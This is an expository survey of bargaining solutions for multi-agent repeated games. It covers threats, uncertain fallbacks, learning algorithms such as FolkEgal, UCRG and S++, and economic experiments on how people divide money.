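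The utilitarian solution does not change because it ignores the disagreement point. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions remain at (3, 1.5) because the disagreement point has moved straight towards them, from (0, 0) to (4/3, 2/3), along a line with slope 1/2. At (3, 1.5), player 1's advantage over the disagreement point is therefore still twice player 2's. The Nash solution requires this ratio because player 1 gains two points along the frontier for each point player 2 loses. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution requires it because the ideal point, (4, 2), is on the same line and does not move.

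The Nash solution stays the same if the disagreement point moves part of the way to it. *Characterizing the Nash and Raiffa bargaining solutions by disagreement point axioms* (1991) uses this property as the main axiom to characterize the Nash solution without independence of irrelevant alternatives. The property suits agents that use current play as their disagreement point. If they adopt the Nash target in half of all rounds and play as before in the others, recomputing the target from their new average gives the same result.

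The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution does not have this property in general, because moving the disagreement point can also change the ideal payoffs. In the grid game, moving the disagreement point halfway from (0, 0) to the target of (47.7, 26.8) cuts A's ideal payoff from 74.9 to 61.3 and leaves B's at 42.1. The target becomes (44.9, 29.6), so agents that recomputed the target after partly adopting it would keep changing their plan.

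### A total that ignores the fallback

Tossou and colleagues give an example in which the plain utilitarian solution selects a target that a player has good reason to refuse. It is a variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma:

| | Player 2: C | Player 2: D |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: C** | 0.8, 0.8 | 0.1, 1.8 |
| **Player 1: D** | 1.8, 0 | 0.3, 0.3 |

The largest total payoff, 1.9, comes from player 1 choosing C and player 2 choosing D. Player 1 then gets 0.1 per round, although it can guarantee itself 0.3 by always choosing D. No threat of punishment can make player 1 keep choosing C, because it can get at least 0.3 per round even while player 2 punishes it.

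Under the egalitarian solution, the players alternate between the two unequal outcomes, with player 1 getting the 1.8 in 17 rounds out of every 35. Each averages 162/175, or about 0.926, which is more than the 0.8 they would get from both choosing C. (The paper prints the value as 23/25, or 0.92.)

Requiring the utilitarian solution to give each player at least its maximin value moves it to about (0.3, 1.59). Player 1 is no longer worse off than it would be alone, but it gains nothing from cooperating. Any small change in player 1's disagreement payoff also changes its payoff under the restricted solution by the same amount, so this solution is more sensitive to that disagreement payoff than any of the other three.

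### When the fallback is uncertain

Agents often have to choose a target before they know what would happen if cooperation failed. They could settle now, using the expected disagreement point, or wait until they learn the actual one. Thomson and Chun (1990) studied this kind of uncertainty in *Bargaining with Uncertain Disagreement Points*. A central axiom in later work is disagreement point concavity. As Bossert and Peters (1999) describe it in *Efficient Solutions to Bargaining Problems with Uncertain Disagreement Points*, the axiom requires that every player like settling now at least as much as waiting.

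The frontier again has corners at (0, 6), (4, 5) and (7, 0). Player 2's fallback is 0, and player 1's is equally likely to be 0 or 2.

| Solution | Average if they wait | Target if they settle now, with fallback (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian | (4.75, 3.75) | (4.75, 3.75) |
| Nash | (4.25, 4.58) | (4, 5) |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | (4.82, 3.64) | (4.81, 3.65) |

Under the Nash solution, player 1 loses a quarter of a point by settling now. If its fallback turns out to be 2, the target moves to (4.5, 4.17), but if it is 0, the target stays at the corner and player 1 loses nothing by settling early. Player 1 would therefore wait to learn its fallback, while player 2 would press for an early agreement. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution creates the same conflict, though the amounts here are tiny.

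The egalitarian solution never causes this conflict when the players can equalize their advantages. The average of the two later targets is feasible and lies on the 45-degree line from the expected disagreement point. The egalitarian solution is the highest feasible point on that line, so settling now gives both players at least as much as waiting.

Weaker requirements admit more solutions. *Axioms concerning uncertain disagreement points in 2-person bargaining problems* (Chun, 2021) characterizes a family that includes the egalitarian, Nash and Kalai–Rosenthal solutions. The Kalai–Rosenthal solution resembles Kalai–Smorodinsky but takes each player's ideal payoff from the whole feasible set, so the ideal payoffs stay fixed when the disagreement point moves.

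Bossert and Peters assume more pessimistic players, who judge an uncertain bargain by the smallest gain it might give them. Suppose the disagreement point is either (0, 0) or (0.5, −0.5). The Nash solution is (4, 5) in both cases, which assures the players of gains of 3.5 and 5. If they instead agreed on (3.6, 5.1) in the first case and (4.15, 4.75) in the second, they would be assured of 3.6 and 5.1, which is better for both. Bossert and Peters prove that a solution avoids this inefficiency only if, for each feasible set, it follows a fixed rising path from the disagreement point to the frontier. The egalitarian solution follows the 45-degree line. If players judged bargains by their largest possible gain, no solution would avoid the inefficiency.

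For an agent unsure of its partner's alternatives, these results favour the egalitarian solution, provided the two players' units are comparable.

### Threats chosen to improve the bargain

*Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) extends the bargaining problem to situations where players choose threats that determine the disagreement point. *Bargaining, Reputation, and Equilibrium Selection in Repeated Games with Contracts* (Abreu and Pearce, 2007) describes the model as a two-stage game. Each player first commits to a threat without knowing the other's. The players then receive the Nash solution, with the payoffs from carrying out both threats as the disagreement point. Because the final outcome is always efficient, a threat that helps one player must hurt the other. All equilibria of the threat stage lead to the same final payoffs.

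In the concert game, the Nash solution from a disagreement point (d₁, d₂) gives player 1 a payoff of 3 + (d₁ − 2d₂)/2. Player 1 therefore wants d₁ − 2d₂ to be as large as possible, and player 2 wants it to be as small as possible. Its value for each pair of threats is:

| | Player 2 threatens Bach | Player 2 threatens Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 threatens Bach** | 2 | 0 |
| **Player 1 threatens Stravinsky** | 0 | −2 |

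Whatever the other does, each player does better by threatening to go to its favourite concert, which is Bach for player 1 and Stravinsky for player 2. Each would then go alone, so the disagreement point is (0, 0) and the target is equal turns. Player 2 would gain nothing by threatening to stay at home, because that also leads to (0, 0). When the maximin values were the disagreement point, the option of staying at home moved the target in player 2's favour.

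Some threats do help the player who makes them. Suppose player 2 can sabotage an evening, which gives player 1 −2 and player 2 −0.5 whatever player 1 does. This makes d₁ − 2d₂ equal to −1 and moves the target from (3, 1.5) to (2.5, 1.75), so player 2 gains 0.25 per evening from a threat that is never carried out. In this game, a threat improves on (0, 0) for player 2 if it would make player 1 lose more than twice as much as player 2. If the disagreement point were instead set at the maximin values, it would be (−2, 2/3), which includes player 1's loss from the sabotage but not player 2's. The target would then be Stravinsky every night, which is even better for player 2.

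The weak point of the theory is that player 2 would rather not carry out the sabotage if player 1 refused to give way. Ellsberg (1968) notes in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* that threats are inherently implausible because carrying them out harms the person who made them. Nash avoids this difficulty by assuming that the players are committed to their threats.

Abreu and Pearce replace this assumption with reputation. Their players choose actions and demands in every round, and either player can accept the other's offer at any time, which creates a binding contract for all later play. Each player has a small chance of being a stubborn type that never changes its demand. Ordinary players imitate such types, and each side waits for the other to give in.

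Suppose player 1 insists on 3, which leaves 1.5 for player 2, and player 2 insists on 1.75, which leaves 2.5 for player 1. Both get 0 while they wait. To keep the other willing to wait, each must give in at a certain rate:

rate = interest rate × (what it offers the other − what the other gets while waiting) / (what the other demands − what it offers the other)

Player 1 gives in at a rate of 1.5/0.25, or 6 times the interest rate, and player 2 at 2.5/0.5, or 5 times. The higher rate is an advantage because the more likely an ordinary player is to have given in by now, the more likely it seems that a player still holding out is truly stubborn. Player 2 has to make up for its slower rate by sometimes giving in at the start. If each player, having made its demand, has a one-in-a-million chance of being stubborn, player 2 gives in immediately with probability 0.9.

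If player 2 carries out the sabotage while it waits, the rates become 8 for player 1 and 9 for player 2, so the advantage shifts to the other player. Abreu and Pearce prove that, as stubborn types become very rare, each player can secure almost exactly its payoff from Nash's threat game by demanding that payoff and carrying out its threat while it waits. The result requires each player to have one possible stubborn type that behaves this way.

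Abreu and Pearce (2015), in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, reach the same solution by another route and argue that enforcing threats is much less of a problem in repeated games with contracts than in Nash's one-off setting. Without contracts, the 2007 paper points out, a huge range of outcomes remains possible even when some players might be stubborn, so the theory offers little guidance for two agents that cannot sign a binding agreement. The prediction also depends on players being able to tell the stubborn types apart from the start. Wolitzky (2011), in *Indeterminacy of reputation effects in repeated games with contracts*, relaxes the assumptions about these types and finds that the outcome can again be indeterminate.

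### Does this reward the power to harm?

Sabotage adds nothing that the players could share, yet it raises player 2's payoff under both Nash's threats and the maximin values. Ellsberg uses "coercion" to mean influencing someone's choices by threats, whether the person making them speaks of blackmail or deterrence. Someone who wants a fair target has no obvious reason to give more to the player who is better at coercion. Doing so also has a practical drawback, because an agent that raises its offer whenever its partner acquires a new weapon gives every partner a reason to acquire one.

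An agent has good reason to use the maximin values as a floor, because a partner won't keep to a target that gives it less than it can guarantee itself. This is also the usual defense of measuring gains from those values, but it only justifies the floor. In the concert game with sabotage, an agent could measure gains from an evening apart and then check that the target gives both players more than their maximin values. It would still propose (3, 1.5), which passes easily, since player 2 can guarantee itself only 2/3. The threat of punishment can sustain this target just as well as one that gives player 2 more.

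Abreu and Pearce's result supports a stronger version of the reply. A partner that can use the sabotage might keep using it until the agent gives in, and the agent would lose far more with each evening of waiting than the half point that player 2 is asking for. The strength of this argument depends on whether a binding contract would end the conflict once the agent conceded. Without one, the partner could repeat the threat with a larger demand.

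## What have agents been built to propose, and how did they do?

Researchers have built agents that aim at the egalitarian, Nash or utilitarian solution. Others can work with any of the four rules or find a target during play. Most date from 2003 to 2021. Their designers mainly tested them on small games, with copies of the same agent or other learning algorithms as partners. The experiments show how well an agent can reach a given target, but few compare different targets.

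### Egalitarian agents

Munoz de Cote and Littman published FolkEgal, the algorithm that produced the egalitarian result in the grid game, in 2008. They chose the egalitarian solution because they considered it the fairest of the efficient outcomes, but said one could also justify the Nash solution.

FolkEgal searches the frontier by treating the two players as one planner that maximizes a weighted sum of their payoffs, which is an ordinary single-agent planning problem. It doesn't check every corner because a single round of a grid game allows far too many joint plans. It starts with the best plan for each player alone. If player 1 is ahead under one of these plans and player 2 under the other, the algorithm finds the weights that make the two plans equally good and looks for a better plan under those weights. The new plan replaces the old one that favours the same player, and the search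 repeats until it finds no better plan. On the earlier frontier with corners at (0, 6), (4, 5) and (7, 0), the search starts from (0, 6) and (7, 0), which tie when player 1's payoff has a weight of 6/13. The best plan under that weight is (4, 5), which replaces (0, 6) because player 2 is ahead at both. With the next weight, 5/8, no plan beats the current pair, so the algorithm mixes them to reach (4.375, 4.375). Each step at least halves the area that could still contain a better point, so a few steps are usually enough.

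The algorithm then adds threats that hold a deviating player to its maximin value. Munoz de Cote and Littman compared the results with those of the algorithm that computes a correlated equilibrium at each position, using five grid games:

| Grid game | Correlated equilibrium at each position | FolkEgal |
|---|---|---|
| Coordination | 82.8, 82.8 | 82.8, 82.8 |
| Chicken | 88.3, 43.7 | 83.6, 83.6 |
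| Prisoner's Dilemma | 46.5, 46.5 | 88.8, 88.8 |
| Compromise | 68.2, 70.1 | 78.7, 78.7 |
| Asymmetric | 32.1, 42.1 | 37.2, 37.2 |

The largest improvement was in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player has a private goal at the side, and both can use a nearer goal in the centre. A player scores higher by heading for the centre whatever the other does, so the correlated-equilibrium algorithm sends both there. Munoz de Cote and Littman expected FolkEgal to send both players to the sides, but it found a slightly better plan. One player saves a step by walking to the central goal, then waits beside it until the other is ready to score. The players take turns taking the shorter walk.

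In the compromise game, neither player can reach its goal unless the other steps aside. The correlated-equilibrium algorithm found an elaborate solution that surprised its testers. Player A stands in B's goal, which lets B pass but stops B from scoring. B walks to a far corner and waits until A has returned to its starting position. Both are then three steps from their goals, and they arrive together. FolkEgal's plan takes only five steps in all, and the players swap roles between rounds.

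These results are good evidence for using threats that carry over from one round to the next, but weak evidence for the egalitarian target. In chicken, the Prisoner's Dilemma and the compromise game, the players have equal maximin values and can trade payoffs one for one near the target, so the Nash and egalitarian solutions are the same. In the asymmetric game, the two solutions are nearly the same. FolkEgal's advantage there was only in how the payoff was divided, since the total was about 74.3 under both algorithms.

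The comparison does show that a fair rule can fail if agents apply it at the wrong level. Three versions of the correlated-equilibrium algorithm, which choose the equilibrium at each position with the largest sum of payoffs, the largest minimum payoff or the largest single payoff, gave identical results. Even the version that maximises the minimum payoff at each position leaves A worse off than B, because B has no reason to step aside unless its behaviour in this round affects what A does in later rounds.

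#### Learning the target from unknown payoffs

FolkEgal needs a complete description of the game. *A Novel Individually Rational Objective In Multi-Agent Multi-Armed Bandits* (Tossou, Dimitrakakis and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that know which actions are available but have to learn the noisy payoffs by playing. After each round, both agents see both payoffs. Tossou and colleagues chose the egalitarian solution because it is unique, satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives and individual monotonicity, and is connected to John Rawls's theory of justice.

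Their algorithm, UCRG, keeps an average payoff for each joint action and a margin of error that shrinks as the agents use the action more often. UCRG sets every payoff to the top of its margin of error, computes the egalitarian target of the resulting game, and plays it until the number of times the agents have used some joint action doubles. Then it updates the estimates and computes a new target. The high estimates make the agents explore, because they keep choosing an action whose payoff they have overestimated until experience corrects the estimate. For the maximin values, UCRG uses a lower bound instead. It can compute the target of a game exactly because it only has to compare pairs of joint actions, whereas FolkEgal's search gives an approximation, as Tossou and colleagues point out in the earlier version of the paper.

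The performance measure is regret, the total payoff a player loses compared with playing the true egalitarian solution from the start. After T rounds, each player's regret is at most of order T^(2/3), ignoring logarithmic factors. The upper limit on average loss per round therefore shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/3), so halving it takes about eight times as many rounds. An agent learning alone can typically achieve regret of order √T, so it needs only about four times as many rounds to halve the limit.

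No algorithm can do fundamentally better than T^(2/3) because of the near-tie described earlier, in which a small bonus on one joint action cuts player 2's egalitarian payoff from 1 to just over 0.5. Suppose there are a million rounds and the possible bonus is 0.01 for each player. Detecting a difference that small in noisy payoffs takes on the order of 1/0.01², or 10,000 rounds. If there is no bonus, player 2 loses half a point in each of those rounds, or about 5,000 points in total. If the agents skip the test and always play the action that pays player 2 the full 1, but there is a bonus, player 1 loses 0.01 in each of the million rounds, or 10,000 points. Both losses are on the order of T^(2/3), which is 10,000 when T is a million.

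UCRG handles this by departing slightly from the egalitarian solution. When there may be a near-tie, it gives the player with more to gain its ideal payoff, as long as the other player stays within a small margin of its egalitarian payoff. The margin shrinks over time. In the example, player 1 might give up 0.01 so that player 2 can have 1 instead of 0.51. This isn't strictly egalitarian, but most people would probably consider it a sensible concession when it's uncertain whether the 0.01 is real.

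Tossou and colleagues ran simulations of up to 100,000 rounds, with 50 trials for each algorithm. They compared UCRG with a simpler method that tries each action a fixed number of times and then commits to the target it estimated. In a near-tie game, the simpler method's regret grew in proportion to the number of rounds, so its average regret per round did not shrink. UCRG also had lower regret in a version of rock-paper-scissors.

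The T^(2/3) guarantee applies only when both players use UCRG. Tossou and colleagues assume that an agent knows whether its partner is a copy of itself, and they require only that the agent get its maximin value against any other partner. They solve a hard learning problem, but do not address how to get a different kind of agent to accept the egalitarian target. They also leave open whether agents could learn the Nash or Kalai–Smorodinsky solution in a similar way.

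### Two ways of using the Nash solution

Researchers have used the Nash solution as the expected result of a negotiation between agents and as a standard for judging agents that cannot compute it.

Murray and Gordon, in *Multi-Robot Negotiation*, let the agents bargain before they act. They argue that agents should not choose equilibria separately, because their parts of different equilibria may not fit together. Their agents first agree on a low-payoff equilibrium to fall back on if the talks fail. They then take turns revealing equilibria they have found, and each checks that the other's plans are equilibria. Once neither has more to reveal, they take turns proposing one of the plans or a mixture of them. After each rejection, there is a small chance that the talks end and the fallback takes effect.

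Murray and Gordon describe the target as fair, but agents don't have to care about fairness to reach it. When rational players alternate offers and the risk of a breakdown is small, they agree on a split close to the Nash solution. Suppose two players divide one unit, value it linearly and face a chance *e* of breakdown after each rejection. The first proposer gets 1/(2 − *e*), which is about 0.56 with a 20% chance of breakdown and about 0.503 with a 1% chance. The Nash solution gives each player 0.5.

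Finding equilibria to propose takes the most computation. At each position in the game, the planner keeps a joint action only if neither player would do better by deviating from the plan and then being punished. The planner cannot store the full set of achievable payoffs, so it approximates it with a limited number of points on the set's edge.

The quality of this approximation affected the outcome in both of Murray and Gordon's experiments. In one, two players each controlled one wheel of a two-wheeled robot and had different lists of landmarks to visit. Either could stop the robot by stopping its wheel, which served as both the fallback and the punishment. The problem had about 25,000 positions. With two points per position, the players found only two selfish routes and chose between them with equal probability. With four to 32 points, they found a cooperative route. In the other experiment,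 two suppliers trucked parts to an engine factory, and neither could supply everything the factory needed. Using more points per position moved the agreed plan closer to the true Nash solution.

The robot experiment also confirmed the earlier worry that a player can gain by hiding options. When Murray and Gordon limited one player's computing power, the other could reveal only some of the equilibria it knew and shift the outcome in its favour. The protocol prevents agents from falsely claiming that a plan is stable, but it cannot make them reveal every equilibrium they have found.

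#### When the partner's payoffs are hidden

Crandall and Goodrich (2011), in *Learning to compete, coordinate, and cooperate in repeated games using reinforcement learning*, consider an agent that sees its partner's actions but not its payoffs. Such an agent cannot compute any of the four solutions. They illustrate this with a player who chooses between two rows and has these payoffs:

| | Partner: c | Partner: d |
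|---|---|---|
| **Agent: a** | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| **Agent: b** | 0.0 | 0.7 |

The agent's payoff table is the same in three cases, but the Nash solution gives the agent a different payoff in each. If the partner's payoffs equal the agent's, the agent gets 1. If they are one minus the agent's, the players gain nothing by cooperating, and the agent gets 0.3. In Crandall and Goodrich's third version, the partner gets 0.4 and 0 in the top row and 1 and 0.6 in the bottom row. The maximin values are then 0.3 for the agent and 0.4 for the partner, and the Nash solution gives the agent about 0.68.

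Their algorithm, M-Qubed, therefore has no explicit target. It learns from experience how its actions affect its partner's later behaviour, and balances three tendencies: to play the best reply to what it has learned, to hold out for high payoffs, and to fall back on its maximin strategy when other approaches fail. Crandall and Goodrich then use the Nash solution to judge the result. If *v* is the agent's average payoff, *m* its maximin value and *n* its payoff under the Nash solution, its level of compromise is

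(*v* − *m* + 1)/(*n* − *m* + 1).

A level of 1 means the agent matched the Nash solution. In the third version of the game, an agent that gets only its maximin value scores about 0.73.

Crandall and Goodrich prove that M-Qubed's average payoff is at least its maximin value in the long run. Their experiments show that two copies approach the Nash solution in many two-player games, and that M-Qubed does well in tournaments with 17 learning algorithms. Tossou and colleagues observe that the convergence result rests on simulations of particular games, so it is less secure than FolkEgal's guarantee. Still, it shows that agents can get close to the Nash solution without knowing each other's payoffs, which they would need to calculate it.

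Crandall and Goodrich also doubt that a self-interested agent should aim for any one solution. They value the Nash solution for its efficiency and fairness but note that an agent can sometimes get more. For example, Bully, an earlier program by Littman and Stone, commits to a course of action that favours itself and leaves its partner to respond as best it can. The level of compromise can therefore exceed 1. This measure makes sense for judging a single agent's success, but it gives a higher score to an agent that pushes its partner's payoff below the Nash solution.

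Crandall and Goodrich also discuss Manipulator, an algorithm that does compute the Nash solution and plays its part for a certain number of rounds. If the partner doesn't learn to cooperate, Manipulator switches to responding to the partner's past behaviour, and finally to its maximin strategy. Manipulator needs to know both players' payoffs. Crandall and Goodrich suggest that two copies could communicate their payoffs through their early actions, but a different kind of partner would be unlikely to interpret these signals correctly.

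### Agents that maximize the total

Ronen Brafman and Moshe Tennenholtz (2004), in *Efficient Learning Equilibrium*, proposed that learning algorithms should themselves be in equilibrium, so that neither player would gain by replacing its algorithm with another. In the version they call Pareto efficient, the agents learn to maximize their total payoff. This could leave one player with less than it can guarantee itself, so Brafman and Tennenholtz allow side payments. Side payments are a good reason to choose the utilitarian solution, because they can compensate a player who loses from the plan. This reason does not apply to agents whose payoffs are not transferable. In the grid game, for example, B would get −10 every round without compensation.

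Adam Lerer and Alexander Peysakhovich (2017) applied the same target to games too large to solve exactly. Their *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* introduced approximate Markov tit-for-tat, which trains two policies in advance. The cooperative policy maximizes the sum of both players' rewards, and the selfish policy maximizes the agent's own. During play, the agent starts with the cooperative policy and estimates how much its partner has gained by departing from that policy. When the gain passes a threshold, the agent switches to the selfish policy for long enough to cancel the gain, then returns to cooperation.

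Lerer and Peysakhovich tested the agent in a coin-collecting game and a version of the video game Pong, both symmetric. Two copies of the agent cooperated, and the agent limited what a selfish partner could gain. In symmetric games like these, maximizing the total reward is a natural definition of cooperation and rarely conflicts with the other solutions. In the asymmetric grid game, however, a partner trained on the sum of rewards would classify B's refusal to step aside as a defection and punish it, even though B was only protecting its maximin value.

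The sum has also been a popular objective in simpler learning problems, and Tossou and colleagues list several studies of agents that learn together to maximize it.

### Making the rule interchangeable

The systems so far each commit to one bargaining solution, but much of their work is the same whichever solution they aim for. They have to find the achievable payoffs, discard those that nobody can enforce, and turn the chosen point into a plan. In *Solving Stochastic Games*, Mac Dermed and Isbell separate these tasks from the choice of target. Their algorithm, which extends Murray and Gordon's planner, takes three functions as inputs: one that defines which plans count as equilibria, one that defines the threats, and the bargaining solution itself. A designer can change the target by replacing only the third function.

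They illustrate the method with a "Breakup Game", in which two players take turns choosing to pass or exit. If player 1 exits, the payoffs are 1 and −2. If player 2 exits, they are 2 and −1. Each turn of delay shrinks these payoffs by 10%. When player 1 moves first, the equilibrium payoffs form a triangle with corners at (1, −2), (1, −0.5) and (1.8, −0.9). Suppose the fallback is for player 1 to exit immediately, which gives (1, −2). The utilitarian, egalitarian and Nash solutions are then all (1.8, −0.9), where player 1 passes and player 2 exits on its first turn. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is about (1.63, −0.82), which is better for player 2 because it takes into account player 2's ideal payoff of −0.5.

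The algorithm also fixes two weaknesses in Murray and Gordon's planner, which was not guaranteed to finish in finite time and had no limit on the error from approximating the set of payoffs. Mac Dermed and Isbell stop the calculation once no set shrinks by more than a chosen tolerance in one step. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a tolerance of 0.01, a player could gain at most 0.1 by deviating from the final plan. No exact equilibrium would give both players more than the plan's promised payoffs.

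#### A comparison of all four rules

In 2026, Shedlezki and Agmon applied all four solutions to the same set of problems, which involve the two travellers described earlier. The travellers cross a grid in which each cell takes time to pass through, and certain cells take less time if the two pass through together. They choose their routes only once, so they use a shared lottery to choose between equilibria instead of alternating between them. The fallback is for each to take the route that would be shortest if it travelled alone.

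In each equilibrium, the travellers approach a meeting point separately, stay together for a single stretch, and then part for good. Each possible parting point gives at most one equilibrium worth considering, so the list is short.

Shedlezki and Agmon tested 100 scenarios for each setting of how many cells allowed cooperation and how much time cooperation saved. They also tested about 3,500 scenarios to study journey length and about 2,500 to study the distance between the travellers' routes. In the standard setting, 70% of cells allowed cooperation and the travellers started about three cells apart. The table shows results for scenarios that had more than one equilibrium and in which crossing a cell together took, on average, a tenth or a sixteenth of the time it took alone.

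| Rule | Travel time relative to travelling alone (tenth) | Total time relative to the best possible (tenth) | Total time relative to the best possible (sixteenth) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 0.373 | 1.016 | 1.024 |
| Nash | 0.373 | 1.016 | 1.025 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 0.380 | 1.032 | 1.047 |
| Egalitarian | 0.382 | 1.043 | 1.064 |
| Worst equilibrium | – | 1.099 | 1.138 |
| Separate shortest routes | 1 | 2.83 | 3.47 |

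For these travellers, agreeing on an equilibrium mattered far more than which one they agreed on. Travelling together cut the average journey by more than 60% under every rule, and the rules differed by less than one percentage point. The worst equilibrium took only about 10% more time in total than the best possible plan, whereas travelling separately took almost three times as long.

The utilitarian solution's total time is 1.6% above the best possible because the best plan need not be an equilibrium, as one traveller might do better by leaving early. The egalitarian solution's total is higher because the travellers sometimes use a slower equilibrium to even out their savings. When Shedlezki and Agmon instead chose the single equilibrium with the largest minimum saving, without a lottery, the total was only 3.2% above the best possible.

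The Nash solution is almost identical to the utilitarian one here, although in the asymmetric grid game it was almost identical to the egalitarian one. This is likely because both travellers save a lot of time under every equilibrium. When their gains are large and similar, a minute is nearly the same percentage of each traveller's gain, so the outcome with the larger product of gains usually also has the larger total. In the grid game, the frontier extends to the point where B gains nothing, so the percentages change greatly along it.

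These results may not apply to other settings. The travellers' gains were directly comparable, their journeys were of similar length, and both travellers used the same rule in every test. Many scenarios had only one relevant equilibrium, so there was nothing to choose between. The average number of relevant equilibria rose from 1.02 when 10% of cells allowed cooperation to 2.58 when all of them did.

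### Partners with different targets

Stastny and colleagues studied what happens when agents use different rules. They adapted approximate Markov tit-for-tat so that the cooperative policy could maximize any welfare function. A welfare function scores how good an outcome is for both players together, using, for example, the sum of payoffs or the product of gains. In their asymmetric games, cooperation fell most when the two agents had different welfare functions. An agent tends to see a partner with a different welfare function as a defector and punish it. The partner retaliates, and both end up worse off than if they had shared either function.

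They then gave agents a set of acceptable welfare functions and let them switch if the partner seemed to be following a different one from the set. These agents cooperated with a wider range of partners, but a partner could exploit their flexibility by refusing to switch. In the concert game, suppose player 2 accepts both the utilitarian and egalitarian solutions, while player 1 accepts only the utilitarian one. They go to Bach every night, and player 2 gets 1 instead of the 2 it would get from Stravinsky. This is still better than the 0 it would get if both refused to switch. But the risk of being exploited gives each designer a reason to make their agent less flexible, and if both do, cooperation fails again.

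Crandall's 2014 paper on disappointment in repeated games introduced S++, an algorithm that uses the payoff table to list targets it could enforce, rather than starting from a standard of fairness. Each target is one joint action or an alternation between two. For each target, S++ has strategies that lead, by playing the agent's part and punishing deviations, and strategies that follow a partner who is leading. It also has a maximin strategy for protection against hostile partners.

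S++ chooses among these strategies using an aspiration level, the average payoff that currently counts as good enough. It picks a strategy that could achieve this level and keeps using it while the results are satisfactory. After each cycle of play, the aspiration level moves part of the way towards the payoff the agent received, so an agent that is doing badly can then choose strategies with less ambitious targets.

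A simplified version of the concert game shows how this process can select an outcome. Suppose each player starts by aspiring to its ideal payoff, 4 for player 1 and 2 for player 2, and they miss each other every evening. Both receive nothing, so their aspirations fall by the same percentage each time. When the aspirations have fallen by a quarter, to 3 and 1.5, taking equal turns becomes acceptable to both players at the same time. This is the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution with (0, 0) as the disagreement point, although nobody programmed it as a target. Different starting aspirations could lead to a different outcome, and a player that lowers its aspirations more slowly can sometimes get a better deal. The learning parameters therefore implicitly determine which outcome is chosen.

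In *Cooperating with machines*, Crandall and colleagues (2018) compared 25 algorithms across many two-by-two games and found that S++ performed best overall. They then added the ability to exchange simple messages and called the result S#, which they designed to cooperate with people as well as with other programs. An S# agent announces its plan and comments on how the partnership is going. When its partner proposes a plan, S# favors strategies compatible with the proposal, as long as they could meet its aspiration level. This avoids much of the trial and error that two S++ agents need to discover each other's targets.

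One of their test cases, the block game, shows why targets with two joint actions are useful. Two players take turns choosing from nine numbered blocks until each has three. A player scores the sum of its numbers if its blocks make a valid set, such as three of the same shape. The players can divide the blocks so that each scores 18. One player can also take the best set, worth 40, while the other takes a set worth 10, and they can swap roles in the next round. Both then average 25, which is the Nash solution of the repeated game.

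An agent that applied the egalitarian rule to each round separately would choose 18 each, because the worse-off player gets only 10 under the other plan. Applied to average payoffs, the same rule selects alternation, which gives each player an average of seven more points per round. The player who takes 10 first has to trust that the other will give up the best set in the next round.

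## Which of these outcomes do people settle on?

A person can refuse any target an agent proposes, so it matters which outcomes people accept from each other. Economists have tested this since the 1970s, mostly by giving two strangers a few minutes to divide something worth money. If they do not agree, each gets a fallback the experimenters fixed beforehand. Experimenters observe money rather than utility, so the predictions below apply each solution to money, except where the players divide lottery tickets.

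### Equal money from unequal chips

Nydegger and Owen (1974), in *Two-Person Bargaining*, had 30 pairs of male students bargain face to face, with ten pairs in each of three conditions. In the first, pairs had a dollar to divide. In the second, they also had a dollar, but player 1 could take at most 60 cents. In the third, they had 60 poker chips, each worth two cents to player 1 and one cent to player 2. Pairs that failed to agree got nothing from the bargain. The table gives payoffs in cents, with player 1's first.

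| Condition | Nash | Kalai–Smorodinsky | Egalitarian | Utilitarian | All ten pairs chose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One dollar | 50, 50 | 50, 50 | 50, 50 | Any full division | 50, 50 |
| One dollar, player 1 capped at 60 | 50, 50 | 37.5, 62.5 | 50, 50 | Any full division | 50, 50 |
| 60 chips | 60, 30 | 60, 30 | 40, 40 | 120, 0 | 40, 40 |

Only the egalitarian solution predicts all three results. The result with the cap is evidence against Kalai–Smorodinsky, and the result with the chips is evidence against both scale-invariant solutions. By splitting the money from the chips equally, each pair got 80 cents in total when they could have had 120. Nydegger and Owen had predicted that each player would take 30 chips, and they concluded that people try to compare utilities whenever they can.

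A complete lack of variation is rare in experiments on people. Talking face to face over small sums probably contributed to it here, because later experiments with anonymous partners produced more varied agreements. Both players' fallback payoffs were also zero, so the design cannot distinguish equal gains from equal earnings.

### What the players know about each other's prizes

Scale invariance is a claim about utility, so someone could defend it by saying that money and utility differ. Roth and Malouf (1979), in *Game-theoretic models and the role of information in bargaining*, addressed this defence by having players divide 100 lottery tickets. Each ticket gave its holder a 1% chance of winning a prize specific to that player. If we set a player's utility to 0 for not winning and 1 for winning, their expected utility is their share of the tickets, whatever their attitude to risk. The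 Nash solution is then 50 tickets each, whatever the sizes of the two prizes.

The players sat at separate computer terminals and did not know who their partners were. In 11 pairs both players knew both prizes, and in eight pairs each player knew only their own. The table shows how many more tickets, on average, player 1 received than player 2.

| Prizes (player 1, player 2) | Cap on player 2's tickets | Both know both prizes | Each knows only its own |
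|---|---|---|---|
| $1, $1 | None | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| $1, $1 | 60 | 1.9 | −1.3 |
| $1.25, $3.75 | None | 34.6 | −2.5 |
| $1.25, $3.75 | 60 | 21.6 | 2.5 |

With the unequal prizes, equal expected winnings would require a gap of 50 tickets, a split of 75 to 25. When players knew both prizes and there was no cap, the gap was more than two thirds of that size. Every solution that depends only on the feasible set and the disagreement point fails to predict this effect of knowing both prizes, because the knowledge changes neither. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution predicts a gap of 25 in both games with a cap, but the second row shows almost no gap.

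The 50 tickets each in the right-hand column match the Nash solution, but they would also result if people simply divide whatever is in front of them equally. Roth and Malouf (1982), in *Scale Changes and Shared Information in Bargaining*, separated the two explanations using 184 games in which players divided chips. In half of the games, each chip for player 2 used up two that player 1 could have had, so the Nash solution was 75 chips for player 1 and 37.5 for player 2. Players who did not know what the other's chips were worth still mostly chose 50 each. In these games, the average gap between the two players' shares was between two and about seven chips, compared with 37.5 under the Nash solution.

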